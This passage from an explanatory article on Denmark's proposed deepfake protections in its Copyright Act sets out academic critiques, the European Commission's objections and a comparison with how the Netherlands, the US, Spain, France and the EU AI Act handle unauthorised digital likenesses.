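A court order could reduce this work. In 2019, in a case the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek brought against Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice held that national courts may order a host to remove identical copies of unlawful content as well as the original post. The reported gap in the removal clause therefore matters more. Suing the influencer instead would achieve little, because a Danish judgment is hard to enforce against someone in Russia.

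Karttunen expected large platforms to comply with notices by geo-blocking, which means hiding a video from users who appear to be in Denmark. People in Sweden or Germany could still watch it, as could a Dane who used a virtual private network to appear to be abroad.

Jones reported that Danish intelligence believed this campaign was also meant to influence Greenland's election in March 2025. But the Danish rules would not automatically cover Greenland, so a platform could block a deepfake of Hønge in Denmark and still show it to voters in Greenland.

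## Is copyright the right law for this, and what have other countries chosen?

Critics of the bill mostly share its aim but object to its place in the Copyright Act. Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch professor of copyright law, made the best-known version of this objection in *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands*, published on Kluwer Copyright Blog in August 2025, while the first draft of the Danish bill was out for consultation. The post also covers a similar Dutch draft.

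### Hugenholtz's argument

Copyright and neighbouring rights forbid people to use protected material without permission, but their main purpose is to get the material used. A songwriter with an exclusive right can sell licences to streaming services, which then bring the song to the public. Hugenholtz argued that a similar right in a person's own features would work the same way and make deepfakes "a new licensing opportunity", even though the politicians wanted to reduce their number.

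He would choose the law according to the harm, with privacy law covering harm to privacy and reputation, and media or election law covering harm to trust in the media or to democracy. The Danish ministry named all these concerns in its notes, but an individual right of consent does little for some of them. For example, if a party leader agreed to a flattering fake of himself, section 73 a would not stop it, even though it would deceive voters as much as one made without his consent.

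Hugenholtz objected to the general protection, but he thought a new right made sense for performers because they already make their living by licensing their performances and their existing rights do not cover digital replicas.

He also doubted that ordinary people need a new right. Victims in continental Europe can already use image rights, data protection law, tort law and several criminal offences. A 2022 study for the Dutch Ministry of Justice concluded that Dutch law was sufficient and that the real problem was enforcing it against anonymous people whose location is unknown.

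That conclusion applies only partly to Denmark. Dutch law has a statutory portrait right, while Danish protection of a person's image is partly unwritten. The Danish proposal also mainly targets platforms, which can remove a video without knowing who posted it.

### What the drafts take from copyright

Hugenholtz's description fits the performers' protection well. Section 65 a(3), which is the same in both drafts, applies a long list of the Copyright Act's provisions to imitations of performances. The list includes sections 50 to 57, which contain rules on collective licences and on contracts that transfer rights, as well as section 61 on inheritance and section 62, which limits what creditors can seize. The tribunal that settles licensing disputes would also have jurisdiction. A singer could therefore trade in imitations of her performances much as she trades in recordings of them.

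The general protection has none of this. Section 73 a of the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* incorporates only two provisions from the rest of the Act, both exceptions that permit use without consent. The strict consent rule is also a poor basis for a market, because a buyer can't rely on consent that the seller may withdraw.

Some of Hugenholtz's evidence on this point comes from the Dutch draft, which applies the existing law of copyright contracts to everyone's deepfake right. But the Danish ministry moved somewhat in the direction he feared when it let contract law govern the withdrawal of contractual consent. People could also still sell their consent under section 73 a, as they could under almost any rule based on consent. Models and athletes already sell the use of their pictures in countries that treat image rights as personality rights. Moving section 73 a to another statute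 would not end the trade in likenesses, though it might avoid suggesting that parliament wants to encourage that trade.

The ministry does not claim that section 73 a is copyright. According to Karttunen, the Danish authorities acknowledged in the notes to the notified draft that they did not intend to give citizens a new copyright. Karttunen thought they were trying to supplement, and possibly codify, unwritten principles on personality rights. The notified draft also adds "etc." after "copyright" in the title of the Copyright Act.

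In a written question on 14 October 2025 about Hugenholtz's criticism, Katrine Daugaard asked the minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, why the rule should be in that Act at all. She also asked why the ministry had linked the new rights to Article 17 of the EU copyright directive, which makes large platforms responsible for uploads. Folketinget's record of the question, *Spørgsmål 26* (2025), lists it as "not answered", and it is unclear whether or how the minister later replied.

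The ministry's notes only partly explain the choice of copyright law. The new rules are meant to trigger platforms' duties under the DSA, but a rule in a privacy statute would do that too. The better, practical reasons are that the performers' right belongs in the Copyright Act anyway and that platforms have long experience of copyright complaints.

### Personality rights or criminal law?

Alma Eggers took a position between Hugenholtz and the Danish government in *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She separated deepfakes by the harm they do. Pornographic fakes injure a person's dignity, imitations of singers and actors take the economic value of their identity, and political fakes mainly harm the public. She thought an intellectual property right suited imitations of performers but could not replace personality rights for pornographic fakes.

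Her argument for such a right starts from a difference between deepfakes and photographs. A photograph captures a real moment in someone's life, while a deepfake is an avatar generated from their outward appearance. Eggers found that appearance easier to separate from the personality, and therefore less objectionable to license. Personality rights are also mainly defensive. They help a victim stop a use, but damages are hard to assess because courts have no established standard for what the use was worth.

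The Danish drafts would give ordinary people little of this advantage, because they extend the Copyright Act's rule on damages only to performers. Eggers also wanted any such right to include moral rights at least as strong as those in continental copyright law. Moral rights protect the personal bond between authors and their works. Section 65 a(3) does apply section 3 of the Act, on moral rights, to imitations of performances.

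Other critics doubt that copyright is the right law. Luca Schirru, an intellectual property lawyer whom Fleck interviewed, favours personality rights instead because they directly concern a person's image, voice and identity. In a presentation, *Copyright extension* (2025), Stina Teilmann-Lock of Copenhagen Business School asked whether personal features are a subject for copyright and whether the proposal would regulate a market for avatars.

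A general personality right would be the most coherent solution, but it would take Denmark much longer to write. Parliament would have to decide how the right applies to genuine photographs, biographies, news and advertising as well as to deepfakes. Section 73 a avoids these questions by covering only realistic digital imitations.

Justitia, the think tank that criticised the limit on satire, reportedly considers criminal law a better fit than copyright law. Denmark's criminal offence of identity misuse is narrower than section 73 a, and its preparatory notes leave room for parody, satire and art, with more freedom when the person depicted is well known.

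The disadvantage is that victims usually have to bring the case themselves, because identity misuse and defamation are subject to private prosecution in Denmark. The public prosecutor may act at the victim's request in certain cases. Identity misuse carries a maximum sentence of six months in prison, but that is little use if the victim cannot identify the offender. Platforms would also have more to decide, because a moderator can tell whether a video is a realistic imitation much more easily than whether publishing it was unjustified and improper.

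### The case for the Danish approach

Danish lawyers, including the law firms' association Danske Advokater, have supported the aim of giving victims more legal certainty. Their support is compatible with many of the criticisms above, because a clear rule in another statute would also provide certainty. But the Folketing was not considering such a rule, and debating the ideal place for one does little to help somebody who finds a fake of herself online.

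Dirk Visser, a law professor at Leiden, disagreed with Hugenholtz's view that existing law is adequate. In Leiden University's *Copyright over your own face and voice* (2025), he called the shortcomings of current legislation, including the General Data Protection Regulation, "a serious flaw". The AI Act only requires disclosure. A film-maker who used a famous actor's likeness without permission would comply with the Act by stating that it is a deepfake, but the actor would still have lost control of his face.

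Visser's example is a good argument for a consent rule, but the Danish drafts do not fully create one because of how they treat labels.

The case for using copyright law is easiest to make for performers. David Bateson voices the main character in the video game *Hitman*. According to Mathiasen and colleagues, more than 7,500 people used a clone of his voice before Rettighedsalliancen, the Danish rights holders' alliance, got it removed. Bateson earns his living with his voice, so a right that lets him charge for its use or refuse it is an ordinary response. A licence fee would not remedy another deepfake that Mathiasen and colleagues mentioned, which two opposing parties made of Mette Frederiksen, then prime minister, and posted on X.

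### The European Commission's objections

The Commission sent its comments on the notified draft on 3 February 2026. Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain and wider exceptions to copyright, obtained them and summarised them in *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (2026). Communia opposes the Danish approach, so it had an interest in stressing the criticism. But Preiss's *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *Denmark*, a summary in a database of technology regulation, report the same main concerns.

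The Commission largely agreed with Hugenholtz about the general protection. It found that intellectual property, which supports markets in creative work, is conceptually ill-suited to protecting personal features. EU law developed the term "making available to the public" for works and similar material, and the Commission expected inconsistencies if Denmark applied it to a face or a voice. It invited Denmark to consider "other instruments, other than copyright legislation".

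The Commission's objections to the performers' protection were more technical and could be harder to avoid, because EU law already harmonises performers' rights. The Commission wanted a clearer definition of an imitation. EU law protects performers against the copying of their recorded performances, but an imitation can be made without copying a recording. Denmark answered that an imitation is a manipulated reproduction of the performance, and that a reproduction does not necessarily require a recording.

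That answer raises a problem with the right's duration. EU law generally limits performers' rights to 50 years after the performance, or 70 years after publication for a released sound recording, while the draft's protection lasts until 50 years after the performer's death. If an actor gives a stage performance in 2027 and dies in 2070, the EU term would end in 2077 and the Danish one in 2120. According to Communia, EU law does not permit the longer term. Denmark could reply that protection against imitations is a new national right outside the EU rules, but this would be hard to reconcile with its claim that an imitation is a kind of reproduction.

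The Commission also objected to the near-filter for performers, because it would stretch Article 17 too far and could disrupt the EU's internal market.

According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission said that the labels required by the AI Act should not affect whether the bill covers an imitation. Following this advice would strengthen the bill, since a clearly labelled fake nude would no longer escape the general protection merely because of its label.

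Under the TRIS directive, Denmark must take the comments into account as far as possible, but they are not binding and do not block adoption. The Commission could have extended the waiting period by issuing a "detailed opinion", a stronger kind of objection. Ignoring the comments would still be risky for Denmark, because the Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice. It is unclear how far the October 2026 bill reflects the comments.

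Video Games Europe, the industry's trade body, complained of overlapping rules and the cost of checking every character and voice line. A studio with thousands of lifelike background characters could plausibly face that cost, since section 73 a does not require intent. The definition removes part of the problem because it excludes recognisable fantasy figures. Games with realistic people in realistic settings would be more exposed, especially if a studio used AI to generate voices and one sounded too much like a real person's.

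### Denmark's campaign in the EU

Denmark used its presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2025 to promote its approach, and Engel-Schmidt urged other governments and the EU to adopt similar rules. His main success was a declaration on culture and media as a safeguard for democracy. Ministers from five European countries outside the EU and every member state except Hungary signed it. One of its principles is that citizens must be protected against digital replicas of their personal characteristics made without consent.

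The principle leaves open what kind of law should provide that protection. In reply to a questionnaire from the Danish presidency on image, voice and likeness, several member states said that concerns about deepfakes go beyond copyright, Karttunen reported. In her January 2026 paper for the European Parliament's research service, she suggested that Denmark's initiative might show the need for a new EU-wide category of illegal content. She also mentioned stricter enforcement of existing rules and better detection tools as alternatives. According to the Danish minister, Ireland had announced that it would follow the Danish rules.

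Some Danes would have preferred to start at EU level. KreaKom, a trade association for advertising and communication agencies, argued in the Danish outlet Altinget that special Danish copyright rules would stifle creativity and slow AI development. Daugaard also asked the minister about that criticism and whether the government had considered common EU rules (Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 27*, 2025).

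No EU proposal for a general right over one's likeness seems to have followed. The European Parliament adopted a report on copyright and generative AI on 10 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News EU JURI Generative AI Copyright Report 2026*, but it was mainly about the use of protected works to train AI. In May 2026, the Commission published plans for a new copyright directive. Its stated aims, as summarised in Europalov's *Opphavsrettsmiljø for europeisk kreativitet og innovasjon*, include stronger enforcement and easier licensing between rights holders and AI companies.

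### What other countries have chosen

Most governments that have acted on deepfakes have not used copyright law. The table compares Denmark's proposal with some of the alternatives.

| Place | Kind of law | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Personality right in the Copyright Act, plus a performers' right | Sharing realistic imitations without consent | Bill introduced October 2026 |
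| Netherlands | Neighbouring right for everyone | Sharing deepfakes without consent | Draft, still under debate in March 2026 |
| United States (NO FAKES bill) | New federal intellectual property right | Unauthorised digital replicas of voice and likeness | Before a Senate committee in June 2026 |
| Spain | Civil law on honour, privacy and image | Unauthorised uses of image and voice, including deepfakes | Government draft, January 2026 |
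| France | Criminal law | Sharing unlabelled fakes, and sexual deepfakes | In force |
| EU | Ban in the AI Act | AI systems for sexualised deepfakes of real people | Set to apply from 2 December 2026 |

The Dutch draft is closest to Denmark's general protection, but it makes the right more tradable. Protection would last for 70 years after death, compared with 50 under the Danish bill. People could not sign away the whole right, except where a film or record producer commissions the deepfake. Without that restriction, an aspiring model could sell all future control of her face in her first contract. The Danish drafts rely on specific and revocable consent to prevent this.

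Hugenholtz noted that the American NO FAKES bill has met the same criticism about licensing. In the version introduced in April 2025, a living person could license the right for no more than ten years at a time and could not transfer it outright. These limits reduce the danger that people will sell the right for life, but they also show that the drafters expected a market in such rights.

American game companies have made much the same complaints about the NO FAKES Act as Video Games Europe made about Denmark's bill. The Entertainment Software Association told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the definition of a digital replica was too broad, according to PocketGamer.biz's *ESA warns No Fakes Act could create legal uncertainty*. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *The NO FAKES Act and the Video Game Industry*, thought the definition could cover photorealistic athletes and even background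 characters. The committee planned to consider amendments on 11 June 2026, and it is unclear whether the bill has advanced since.

Spain protects a person's image through personality rights, the kind of law that most of Denmark's academic critics prefer. Its Organic Act 1/1982 already lets people bring civil claims when someone violates their honour, privacy or image. In January 2026, the Spanish government approved a draft that would update these rules and expressly cover deepfakes. The draft still needed consultation and a second cabinet decision before it could go to parliament. Denmark has no personality rights statute that it could amend in the same way.

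Quebec is a simpler example of the same approach. Under its Civil Code, using a person's name, image, likeness or voice for anything other than legitimate public information can be an invasion of privacy. The law professor Daniel Gervais mentioned this in a comment on Hugenholtz's post and asked whether Dutch courts could reach a similar result without a new law.

France makes it a crime to share AI-generated content that shows a person's image or words without consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or expressly labelled. Sexual deepfakes are a separate offence, so a label does not excuse them, a point the Danish drafts leave open. Italy also added criminal provisions on AI-generated content in 2025, and South Korea has used criminal law against sexual deepfakes and election rules against deceptive political ones, according to IP Helpdesk.

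An EU directive on violence against women requires criminal penalties for sharing intimate deepfakes without consent, and member states have until June 2027 to apply it. The directive does not bind Denmark, which has opted out of EU justice policy, so Denmark's own Criminal Code still governs such cases there.

The ban in the AI Act applies at an earlier stage than any of these laws. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to prohibit AI systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate depictions of identifiable people without their explicit consent (Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Omnibus Deal's Deepfake Ban*). In *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch had welcomed the plan, arguing that sexualised deepfakes overwhelmingly affect women and discourage them from taking part in democratic life. They also wanted careful drafting to protect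 legitimate uses.

Somebody turned streamer Marie Watson's holiday photograph into a nude. The EU ban might have kept the tool off the market, while the Danish bill would help only after someone had shared the picture. The EU ban would make no difference for Karsten Hønge or Zenia Stampe, because fake political statements are not sexual.
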